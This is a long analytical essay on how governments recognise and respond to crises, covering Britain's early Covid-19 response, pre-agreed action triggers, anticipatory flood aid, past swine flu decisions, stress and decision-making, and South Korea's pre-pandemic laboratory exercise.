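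In a slow crisis, a government loses little by waiting and can learn a lot. The sea is rising by about 4 millimetres a year, so a coastal town can spend a year surveying its shoreline with little added risk, and may avoid building a wall in the wrong place. The town may have less time to decide than it seems if the wall takes 20 years to build, but it is usually sensible to spend another few months collecting data. In a fast epidemic, waiting another week for data can use up all the time available to act.

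### Britain from January to March 2020

Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month" for Britain in *Module 2 Report*, the statement she released with her inquiry's second report in November 2025.

The first warnings came early enough to act on. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and sealed off the city on 23 January. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, and Britain confirmed its first cases the next day. By then Hancock, the health secretary, had chaired meetings of COBR about the virus.

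Hallett accepts that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, could at first monitor the situation without leading the response, because officials still knew little about the virus and the health department was the designated leader for pandemics. By mid-February the virus was clearly spreading between countries. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that all four British governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch it in the reasonable worst case. An emergency of that size would affect every department, and a health secretary could not direct the others. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's full report, therefore says Johnson should have been chairing COBR by 18 February at the latest, but he first did so in early March.

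On 12 February, ministers held Exercise Nimbus, a tabletop exercise in which they imagined the British epidemic as it might stand two months later. The exercise covered the right disease and involved many of the right people, but it produced no urgency. Newswav's *Johnson and Cummings oversaw ‘toxic and chaotic’ Downing Street* reports that Covid-19 was not among the top five issues on Johnson's desk in mid-February, and The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break that month.

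BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, a leading epidemic modeller, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed. He said civil servants would have known of this concern. But ministers also heard that the country was well prepared. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes some of the health department's assurances as misleading. It also blames limited testing, which hid how far the virus had spread. The testing system that officials failed to build after Exercise Alice would have helped leaders to recognise the crisis as well as to control it.

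The scientific advice was not always ahead of the politicians either. Containment had failed by 12 March, but government scientists had not recommended abandoning it earlier because they did not know how widespread the virus was. According to BBC News, Whitty, the chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give it up. The inquiry found that Vallance and other scientists were wrong to advise against an early lockdown, according to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*.

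On 10 March Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London sent a Downing Street adviser a paper called "Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions". He was extremely keen for Johnson to see and understand it, according to a transcript from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Britain was still working out what should trigger restrictions when it already needed them. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and asked households with symptoms to isolate, and on 23 March it ordered everyone to stay at home.

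It is hard to know what Johnson would have done if he had taken charge on 18 February. His advisers were not yet recommending restrictions, and nobody had worked out an option between voluntary advice and a lockdown. He could have asked for one, ordered more tests and protective equipment, and challenged the health department's assurances. Those steps might have mattered more than an earlier lockdown order, but they would have taken weeks to have much effect.

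Governments had less reason to plead ignorance that autumn, because scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that three of the four governments again acted too late or too weakly. Advisers told the Welsh Government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Every leader recognised the disease by then, so the delays in the other three nations must have come mostly from the difficulty of deciding what to do.

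### A committee for short emergencies

COBR suits emergencies in which ministers, officials and scientists need to coordinate quickly for a few days or weeks. By March 2020, officials doubted that it could manage the government's whole response, and no other structure was ready. On 13 March Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service, advised Johnson to set up four groups of ministers, for health, public services, the economy and international issues. The groups were in place three days later.

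The four groups' responsibilities overlapped, and the minister chairing each one was supposed to scrutinise his own department. Hancock, for example, chaired the health group while officials worried about his department's supplies of ventilators and protective equipment. In May a review recommended replacing the groups with two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and these worked better. The government had therefore been designing its decision-making system while the epidemic was spreading fastest.

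Scotland's emergency structure was also better suited to a flood than to a pandemic. Although officials in Northern Ireland had trained more than 800 civil servants for a no-deal Brexit, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the crisis hub there was very slow to start. Leaders decided to activate it on 16 March, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to staff it, and it did not open until 26 March. If infections double every three days, they increase tenfold during a ten-day delay. Dowden's claim that no-deal planning had left Britain "match fit" looks much weaker in Northern Ireland's case.

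The inquiry wants governments to start with COBR and decide in advance how they will move to a longer-term structure. In its response, the UK Government (2026) cites its crisis manual, the Amber Book. Since April 2025 the manual has recommended the two-committee model by default and explained how to set up a taskforce for a long crisis. Officials have also drafted an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. The Institute for Government thinks the inquiry identified the problem correctly but gave too little detail about how to fix it. The manual provides some of that detail and should save ministers from inventing committees during an emergency, though they will still have to decide when one has begun.

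### What a week might have saved

The inquiry's best-known estimate is that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. It comes from modelling by Ferguson's team and closely matches a result the team published in 2021. In that paper, Edward Knock and colleagues fitted a model of transmission in the community and in care homes to regional data. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model's assumptions were correct, the number of lives saved could therefore have been anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

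The estimate assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as fully as they did on 23 March, when the danger was more visible. It also assumes that the government would not have responded to a smaller first wave by lifting restrictions sooner. The estimate stops on 1 July, and some people who escaped infection in the spring because of an earlier lockdown could have caught the virus in the second wave, although many would have lived until there was a vaccine.

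The estimated 48% reduction means that the week's delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9, less than the factor of five that a doubling time of three days would imply. The most likely reason for the difference is that people were already cutting their contacts during that week.

The strongest criticism rests on that voluntary change. In a 2021 paper, the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March. If so, a compulsory order one week earlier would have saved fewer people than the model implies. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson make the broader complaint that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that the 23,000 figure comes from a model, and giving it without a range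 makes it look more certain than it is.

The case for acting earlier is just as strong if Wood is right. If the advice of 16 March was enough to turn the epidemic, giving it a week or two sooner could have saved many lives without compulsion. Hallett thinks that earlier voluntary measures might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. This matters because lockdowns also cause harm. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) describes how the disruption contributed to inflation and deprivation, which are linked to shorter lives, although any response would have caused some of this harm.

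### Settling the argument beforehand

A trigger is an observable condition, agreed beforehand, that starts a specified action. Without one, officials have to establish what is happening, persuade their superiors that it is serious, choose a response and find the money, usually in that order. If this takes nine days and cases double every three, there will be eight times as many cases when they act. With a trigger, officials settle most of these questions before the crisis, and during it they mainly have to check whether the condition has been met. A minister who acts early can also point to the rule, which gives some protection against accusations of overreacting.

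Somalia had warnings but no trigger for acting on them. From August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, a US-funded monitoring service, warned of a worsening food crisis. Donors greatly increased their aid only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people had died in the crisis, many of them before the declaration. Conflict and restrictions on aid agencies also kept food from people, so earlier money would not have saved everyone. But donors were in effect waiting for a famine, which by definition means people are already dying in large numbers.

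A usable trigger needs a condition that somebody can measure in time to act. "When hospitals are at risk of being overwhelmed" leaves officials to argue about whether the condition has been met. "When three regions report infections that officials cannot link to travel" is clearer, but it works only if those regions have enough tests. Early signals are usually less reliable than late ones, so choosing a condition partly means deciding how many false alarms to accept.

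Someone also has to be responsible for checking the trigger condition and starting the action. The action has to be specific, with money, staff and legal authority already in place. Northern Ireland's leaders activated a crisis hub that had no staff, and FEMA had no contract that would send buses to New Orleans when survivors reached high ground. In both cases, people knew it was time to act but lost days making arrangements they could have made months earlier.

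### Paying for disaster aid before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have used triggers of this kind for about a decade. They agree on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a source of money, then pay out when the forecast reaches the threshold.

The best-known test came in Bangladesh in July 2020. A ten-day flood forecast triggered preparations, and a shorter-range forecast triggered the release of money from a United Nations fund. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 families along the Jamuna river, mostly before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) surveyed nearly 9,000 households and compared those that had received the money with similar households that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly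 terms.

The agency did not choose recipients at random, so they may have differed from non-recipients in ways the researchers could not see. The comparison also shows the effect of receiving money early rather than not at all, which is not quite the effect of a trigger. Clemens Gros and colleagues (2019) faced the same limitation when they studied an earlier Red Cross scheme, which paid Bangladeshi families before the 2017 floods. Those families had better access to food and less high-interest debt, but there was no clear sign that they lost less property.

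Bedru Balana and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem more directly in a trial in north-east Nigeria. They randomly assigned communities so that some families received cash before the expected flooding and others received it afterwards. Families paid early took more precautions and were less likely to cope in harmful ways, such as selling things they needed for their work. The timing of the cash therefore seems to matter in itself, though probably less than receiving it at all.

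The evidence on drought is weaker. In 2017, as a drought developed, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gave Kenyan herders feed for their breeding animals. It estimated a return of about $3.50 for every dollar it spent, mostly from animals that survived and produced more milk. But the agency was assessing its own project, and the value of the animals depends on prices after the drought.

Disaster aid is well suited to triggers because rivers flood often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, and a false alarm does little harm. A poor family still benefits from $53 if there is no flood. Closing a country's schools by mistake does much more harm, and a national government may have no past cases to help it set the right threshold.

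### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

In early 1976 an influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The United States had no formal trigger, but many experts applied an informal one. If a new strain spread between people, they considered a pandemic likely and thought the country should vaccinate. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American.

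Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The virus never established itself outside the base. Some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the programme in December.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg mainly criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. They did not think it was foolish to prepare, since making enough vaccine took months and nobody could rule out a pandemic. But the government could have manufactured the doses in the spring and then waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. Russell Alexander, one of the government's outside advisers, had raised this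 possibility in March and asked what evidence would make his colleagues change course, but they never properly answered him. If officials had agreed that month on what evidence would justify starting injections, most of the vaccine would have stayed in storage.

The formal trigger in 2009 measured the wrong thing, because it tracked how far a virus had spread rather than how severe it was. WHO's pandemic alert scale had six phases, and the highest required sustained community spread in at least two WHO regions, whether the virus was mild or killed one patient in 50. WHO declared phase 6 for a new swine flu virus on 11 June 2009, when the virus had reached 74 countries and most patients were recovering without treatment.

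Several governments had tied their plans and vaccine contracts to phase 6. Britain had signed agreements in 2007 that reserved vaccine for a pandemic. Its response cost about £1.2 billion, and it recorded 457 deaths. A Council of Europe inquiry complained of wasted money and unjustified fear. In her review, Hine judged the British response proportionate overall, given how little anyone knew when ministers had to order vaccine. She also recommended more flexible contracts, since the government had ended up with far more vaccine than it needed. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed more than 280,000 people worldwide in its first year.

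Fineberg later chaired the international review of WHO's performance. His committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but criticised WHO for its complicated phases and for failing to assess severity consistently. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. This avoided another automatic overreaction but gave up some of the speed of the old link.

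Even with better thresholds, a trigger speeds up whatever plan is attached to it, including a bad one. If Britain had tied its 2011 influenza strategy to a trigger, ministers in 2020 might have started the wrong response sooner. Triggers are therefore safest for actions that help in many versions of a crisis and that leaders can reverse, such as expanding testing, ordering supplies or bringing the prime minister into the meetings.

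### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose that acting early against an epidemic costs £2 billion, while missing a severe one costs £50 billion. If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, acting is cheaper on average when

£2 billion < *p* × £50 billion,

so the government should act whenever *p* is above 4%. At that threshold, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false.

A government usually has to choose between imperfect triggers. Suppose severe epidemics begin in five years out of 100. A sensitive trigger catches 90% of them but also goes off in 20% of the years without one. A strict trigger catches 60% but goes off in 2% of the years without one.

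A third option is to act in two stages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sensitive trigger starts preparations costing £0.2 billion, and officials take the full measures only if a second check confirms the threat. Suppose also that the check confirms every real epidemic and rules out 90% of false alarms, but the delay adds £3 billion of harm in each real epidemic.

| Over 100 years | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger | Two stages |
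|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics caught | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Epidemics missed | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Full response to a false alarm | 19 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Total cost | £72 billion | £110 billion | £56 billion |

If each early response costs £2 billion, the sensitive trigger costs less overall than the strict one, even though about four in five of its alarms are false. If each response cost more than about £4 billion, the strict trigger would be cheaper. The two-stage approach is cheapest here, but only while confirmation is quick. If the delay added more than about £6.6 billion of harm per epidemic, it would be better to act fully on the first alarm. The faster an epidemic grows, the sooner the delay causes that much harm.

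The table's figures also depend on people continuing to respond after many false alarms. If leaders ignored half of the sensitive trigger's alarms, real and false alike, the government would miss 2.75 epidemics instead of 0.5, and the total cost would rise from £72 billion to £161 billion, well above that of the strict trigger. This danger is realistic, since Newswav reports that Hallett attributed Johnson's slow start partly to his scepticism after earlier experiences of infectious disease. Such scepticism is less likely if the first stage involves only a meeting and an order for more tests, because few people will remember a false alarm that led to nothing more.

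## Deciding under fear and changing priorities

Leaders who recognise a crisis in time still have to choose a response, often while they are tired, frightened and under attack from opponents. They may then abandon a prepared plan out of fear, to follow other countries, or to pursue a goal the planners never considered.

### What fear does to a choice

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan published an experiment on whether people under stress choose before they have looked at all their options. He gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer, which tracked how they went through the possible answers. Some students expected painful electric shocks, and some of those believed they could control whether the shocks came. The other students faced no threat, and nobody had a time limit. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had seen every option, and they searched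 less systematically. Believing they could control the shocks made no difference. The students' search patterns were also related to their accuracy.

Later work supports the finding that people search less widely under stress, but not a general collapse of judgement. The University of Basel's *Decision making under stress* (2015) describes an experiment by Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague in which stressed people also looked at less information. The researchers left open whether this is a mistake, since a brief search can be sensible when time is short. If infections double every three days, a cabinet that spends a week comparing ten options may do worse than one that spends a day comparing three. *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect* found no significant change in two other habits: reacting differently to the same outcome depending on whether it is described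 as a gain or a loss, and preferring rewards that come sooner. The researchers acknowledge that their threat may have been too mild.

Different emotions can also have opposite effects on how people judge risk. After the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) surveyed 973 Americans for *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. In an account reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008), Lerner explains that the team first identified news clips that made people afraid and others that made them angry. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether the researchers had induced the emotion or people already felt it. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people also supported tougher policies.

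But nearly everyone overestimated the danger. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people, on average, put their own chance of being directly affected by an attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. In a country of about 285 million, even the lower figure would have meant 57 million victims. Baruch Fischhoff, who led a follow-up study, told Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate the chance that anti-terror programmes will succeed.

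Fear sometimes improves decisions. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports experiments in which threatened people accepted bad news on weaker evidence. This is dangerous for a general deciding whether a radar signal is a missile. But in February 2020 British ministers had good evidence that an epidemic was coming and were not alarmed enough, so a little more fear might have helped.

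### Do leaders react like students?

Unlike Keinan's students, prime ministers have usually made hard decisions before, have advisers, and face crises that last for weeks. They are also more likely to fear blame or thousands of deaths than physical pain. Researchers did not test serving national leaders in any of these experiments.

Trained professionals are a closer comparison. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel decided whether to shoot at targets while under threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but they were no worse at telling friends from enemies. Unclear images harmed their decisions more than the threat did, because participants became more inclined to shoot and hit more friends as well as more enemies. If leaders behave similarly, better information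 may improve their decisions more than reducing their fear would.

Advisers can get a leader to consider more options if they have time and disagree with one another. On 16 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers first concentrated on air strikes. Over the next six days they argued about the alternatives in secret, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He might have ordered the strikes if he had been forced to decide on the first afternoon. But advisers who share the same assumptions may only make a leader more confident in the first option. Few governments can also keep an epidemic secret for six days while advisers debate the response.

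### Falling back on habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and shift control to fewer people at the top, and that both changes push them towards the response they have learned best. The paper draws on earlier studies and presents no new data. In one of those studies, by Emory Cowen, people solved puzzles about measuring water with jars. People who had learned a long method kept using it when a shorter one would work, and stress made them more likely to do so.

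The evidence for whole organisations is less clear. Amabile and Conti (1999) found that creativity fell at a large technology company while it was cutting jobs. This fits the theory, but anxious employees may stop offering ideas for other reasons. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, published more than four decades after the original paper, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still ask researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

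Governments' behaviour in 2020 fits only part of the theory. As it predicts, control moved upwards. By May 2020 more than 100 countries had passed emergency laws that gave more power to the executive. This may be weak evidence about the effects of fear, because emergency laws are designed to do that. Lockdowns are harder to reconcile with the theory. Within weeks, dozens of governments ordered their whole populations to stay at home, which no modern government had been in the habit of doing.

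The theory helps explain why a written plan can have so little influence. People fall back on what they have practised, and few ministers had practised the 2011 influenza strategy that Britain abandoned. Ministers had practised COBR meetings, and they kept using COBR after officials had begun to doubt that it could manage the response. A practised routine can work well in a familiar emergency, but *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review of this research for emergency managers, warns that it often fails against a large new threat.

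### What WHO advised and what governments did

Few plans had a wider audience than WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), which set out 18 recommendations for influenza and linked most of them to the severity of the outbreak. WHO said governments could consider closing schools in a severe pandemic, but should close workplaces only in an extraordinarily severe one. It advised against tracing contacts, quarantining people who had been exposed and screening travellers. It also advised against closing borders, with narrow exceptions such as small islands. The evidence for most measures was very low quality, and none of the recommendations covered ordering everyone to stay at home.

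Influenza usually passes from one person to the next faster than Covid-19 did in 2020, so there is less time to trace contacts. Governments therefore had a good reason not to apply all of this advice to the coronavirus. But when WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it repeated its advice on borders for the new disease and recommended against travel restrictions. WHO had long worried that countries would hide outbreaks if reporting them led to expensive restrictions, as Chatham House's *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?* (2020) explains.

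The United States announced a ban on travellers from China the next day. By the end of March, every country bound by WHO's health regulations had imposed a quarantine, entry ban, flight suspension or border closure, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022). About a quarter had imposed restrictions against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Most governments began with travel warnings or airport screening, which the regulations allowed, so not all of them ignored the advice from the start.

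WHO's own announcements may have encouraged the restrictions. Worsnop and colleagues found that the largest numbers of countries imposed their first restrictions in the days after the emergency declaration and after 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. The pattern remained after they accounted for the spread of the virus and media coverage, and several governments cited one of the two announcements as their reason. WHO was telling governments that the danger was serious while asking them not to impose restrictions that many voters thought were the obvious response. Duck of Minerva's *The WHO Recommends Avoiding Border Closures During Pandemics* (2023) reports that strong majorities in many countries supported the restrictions. Governments that imposed them against WHO's advice had to give it their reasons within 48 hours, but faced no real penalty.

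It is still unclear how much the closures achieved. Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues (2023), in *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, could analyse 103 cases in which a country closed its borders to non-essential travel from everywhere. Transmission fell relative to the earlier trend in 41 cases, rose in 28, and showed no clear change or mixed results in 34. Closures after 21 March were less likely to help. Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, matched similar countries and found no sign that closures slowed the virus, even on islands, although domestic lockdowns were strongly associated with slower spread. Neither study can fully separate the effect of one measure from the effects of others that governments introduced in the same weeks.

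In its new influenza guideline, WHO (2026) still suggests that most countries should not close their borders, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Drawing on Covid-19, it says that islands may benefit if they close before the virus is spreading locally. So the old advice against closing borders was probably right for many of the countries that ignored it, but wrong for some that could have kept the virus out.

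### Copying the neighbours

Governments also adopted domestic restrictions at nearly the same time. About 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four within two weeks in March 2020, despite having very different outbreaks, hospitals and populations. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether these countries were following one another.

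They used daily records from 36 countries between 15 January and 30 March, covering closures of schools and workplaces, cancelled public events, limits on movement and public information campaigns. For each country, they started the clock at the first reported case and asked what made it adopt each measure sooner. Their model was

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …),

where *h*(*t*) is the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted a measure do so on day *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, and each *x* is a possible influence, such as deaths, hospital beds, population density or the number of countries in the same region that had already acted.

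Each earlier adoption in the region raised a country's adoption rate by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%), so three would multiply it by 1.32³, or about 2.3. If a country had a 5% chance of closing its schools on a given day, three earlier closures in its region would raise the chance to about 11%. A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly. Stronger democracies acted somewhat later, but responded more to what their neighbours did.

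This is good evidence that countries adopted measures at about the same time, but weaker evidence that they copied each other. People travel between neighbouring countries, so a school closure in one may be a sign that the virus is close to the other. The number of earlier adoptions can also only rise over time, so a government would appear to follow its neighbours even if it reacted only to pictures of the crowded hospitals in northern Italy, which every government had seen by mid-March. Sebhatu and colleagues partly checked for this. Their results held when they accounted for WHO's announcement of 11 March, and were weaker when they counted adoptions across the whole OECD instead of the region. But adjusting for one date does not account for everything governments learned that month.

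Even if governments did copy their neighbours, the model does not show why. In *Follow my leader*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues suggest that the neighbours might have known something, or that leaders might have feared looking slow. Governments could also resist any pressure to copy. Sweden kept its schools open for younger children after Denmark, Norway and Finland had closed theirs.

### Panic, imitation or sensible updating

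Copying can be sensible if the other governments have done their own analysis. Suppose that a minister thinks closing schools is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that each country's experts reach the correct answer 60% of the time. If three countries close their schools after independent studies, the odds that closing is right become

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)³ ≈ 3.4 to 1,

or about 77%. If the second and third countries merely copied the first, the minister has learned from only one study, and the probability is 60%. In March 2020 many governments moved within days of one another, so they probably had far fewer independent studies than closures to learn from.

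Governments had new evidence about lockdowns. Before January 2020, planners could reasonably doubt that a modern state could confine a city of 11 million people, or that doing so would stop a respiratory virus. By the end of February, China had done it and its reported cases had fallen sharply. Northern Italy then showed how quickly an uncontrolled outbreak could fill a rich region's hospitals. A government that changed its plan for these reasons was responding to evidence, even if its ministers were also frightened. *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020* (Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues) found that stricter policies were associated with slower growth in deaths and lower peaks, which also suggests that the change of course was reasonable.

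Many governments locked down late, after weeks of argument, so panic is a poor explanation for the lockdowns as a whole. Imitation probably affected when governments acted more than whether they thought drastic action was necessary. Late border closures are harder to defend as a response to new evidence. By the second half of March, the virus was already spreading inside many of the countries that closed their borders, and the new evidence from China and Italy was mainly about domestic restrictions. Public demand and the fear of looking slow seem more likely reasons for the closures.

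These judgements concern groups of countries. To classify a single decision, one would need the papers that ministers saw. Someone who changed their mind in response to new evidence should be able to name the fact that changed the advice and be willing to reverse the decision if that fact turns out to be wrong.

### When the goal moves

A plan can also fail because leaders stop pursuing the goal it was meant to serve. In March 2020 the British government told people to stay at home, protect the health service and save lives, as if these were one aim, but protecting the health service soon conflicted with saving lives. On 17 March health service leaders told hospitals to free beds by quickly discharging every patient who was fit to leave, and over the next four weeks about 25,000 people went from hospitals into care homes, many without a test. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the policy was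 unlawful because it failed to address the risk from patients without symptoms. The number of deaths it caused remains disputed. Public Health England attributed only 1.6% of care-home outbreaks to discharged patients, but it may have missed some because there was so little testing early on.

By summer the economy had become a higher priority. In August 2020 the Treasury paid half the cost of restaurant meals from Monday to Wednesday, up to £10 a person. The scheme made sense as help for restaurants but very little sense as a way to control an epidemic. Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, later told the Covid-19 inquiry that he had not known about it before ministers announced it. The economist Thiemo Fetzer estimated that it accounted for between 8% and 17% of new clusters of infection at the time.

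Leaders also have their own political standing to protect, and this can take priority from the start of a crisis. In the third week of January 2020, according to Scientific American, President Trump posted one reassuring tweet about the coronavirus and roughly 40 about his impeachment hearings, his rallies and defeating the Democrats. Tweets show what a leader is paying attention to in public, but they don't explain his decisions. Health exercises rarely include a political threat to the leader such as an impeachment trial.

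A hypothetical choice shows how much the goal matters. All the figures are invented and cover three months.

| Option | Deaths | Peak demand for hospital beds | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 40,000 | 180% of capacity | £20 billion |
| Close restaurants and large venues | 20,000 | 95% of capacity | £50 billion |
| Full lockdown | 10,000 | 60% of capacity | £110 billion |

A cabinet that wants the fewest deaths should choose the lockdown. One that wants to keep hospitals within capacity at the lowest cost should close restaurants and venues. One that mainly wants to protect output this quarter should rely on advice. Moving from closed venues to a lockdown saves 10,000 more lives for £60 billion, or £6 million each. Ministers who accept every number in the table will still disagree about the lockdown if they disagree about whether that is worth paying.

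Players in an exercise that counts only deaths learn that the lockdown is correct. They never have to defend the £60 billion to a finance minister, or explain to voters why hospitals are half empty while their businesses are closed. When these arguments begin in a real crisis, the players have a preferred option but no practice in defending it or finding a compromise. If other people's priorities change, the players may also assume that those people don't understand the science, and respond by repeating the forecast of deaths. I know of no study that has tested whether exercises with several competing goals lead to better decisions, but judging by the British examples, the conflicts seem easy to foresee.

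### Practising under pressure

Psychologists have tested stress inoculation training as a way to prepare people for fear. Trainees first learn how stress affects them, then practise coping skills, such as controlling their breathing or thoughts, and finally use those skills under gradually increasing pressure. Teri Saunders and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of this training, with 1,837 participants in total. The training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, although the effect on performance was smaller, with a correlation of about 0.3. Much of the anxiety in these studies concerned events such as exams and public speaking, which are very different from a national emergency.

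Later research suggests that the benefits can carry over to new situations. James Driskell and colleagues (2001) found that people trained under one kind of stress kept their gains when the stressor or the task changed. A review by William Low and colleagues (2021) pooled 14 studies from sport and law enforcement and concluded that practising under pressure improved later performance under pressure. Most of these studies measured skills with a clear right answer, such as hitting a target, but a choice between deaths and lost output has no such answer.

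A small Dutch experiment shows why calm practice may not be enough. Raôul Oudejans (2008) had 17 police officers practise shooting. One group fired at cardboard targets, and the other practised while afraid, against opponents who could fire back with coloured soap cartridges. Before the training, both groups shot worse when an opponent fired back. Afterwards, the officers who had practised against opponents shot about as well under pressure as without it, while the others still shot worse under pressure.

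Like the cardboard targets, most tabletop exercises put little pressure on participants, because the room is quiet and nobody's career depends on the answer. The Manchester survey is consistent with this, since responders found the real-time exercise more useful than the tabletop one. But the two exercises also differed in other ways, and a calm discussion may still be the better way to find a gap in a plan.

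Practising under pressure could make matters worse if the exercise always has the same answer. Cowen's puzzle solvers had practised a method until they stopped looking for a better one, and stress made the habit harder to break. A cabinet that rehearses the same influenza plan every year under realistic pressure might follow it faster and more confidently in a pandemic that the plan does not suit. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Ministers could practise this by having a junior official interrupt the exercise with evidence that the plan is failing, to test whether the person playing prime minister stops to listen.

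## Preparing options that leaders can adopt

Practice under pressure may help leaders consider more options, but somebody has to work those options out first. South Korea and Taiwan did much of that work before Covid-19, and the US Treasury did some of it before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. These are among the strongest cases for preparation, although other factors also shaped each government's response.

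### South Korea's exercise and the test it led to

On 17 December 2019, 22 officials and laboratory experts at South Korea's disease agency talked through an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia. *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) describes the scenario, in which a Korean family returns from a tour of China and Hong Kong, the father and grandfather die within days, and colleagues, friends and a nurse fall ill. The participants rule out known diseases, then sequence genetic material from the patients and identify a new coronavirus.

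Two weeks later, China announced the outbreak in Wuhan. The Japan Times (2022) calls the timing a fluke but attributes the choice of subject to South Korea's serious MERS outbreak in 2015. Lee Sang-won, who led the exercise, also called it "blind luck", according to RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020). He said the exercise had saved a lot of time in developing tests and identifying cases.

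*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, provides most of the dates needed to check how much time preparation saved.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | Participants in the exercise see the need for a test that detects any coronavirus |
| 3 January 2020 | The agency decides to test suspected cases, and soon adds a general coronavirus test |
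| 7 January | The first suspected patient arrives, and all her tests are negative |
| 12–13 January | China shares the virus's genome, and a specific test appears on WHO's website |
| 20 January | The general test and sequencing confirm the first Korean case |
| 24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories can run the general test |
| 31 January | All 18 can run the specific test |
| 4 February | The government approves the first commercial test kit |
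| 9 March | 118 institutions can together run about 20,000 tests a day |

In 2018, a task force began drawing up the algorithm that the agency later used to look for the cause of an illness, although RNZ also credits the exercise with it. The algorithm groups unknown diseases by their symptoms, such as fever with bleeding or trouble breathing, and lists the known causes that laboratories should rule out for each group. The agency would have had this method in January 2020 even without the exercise.

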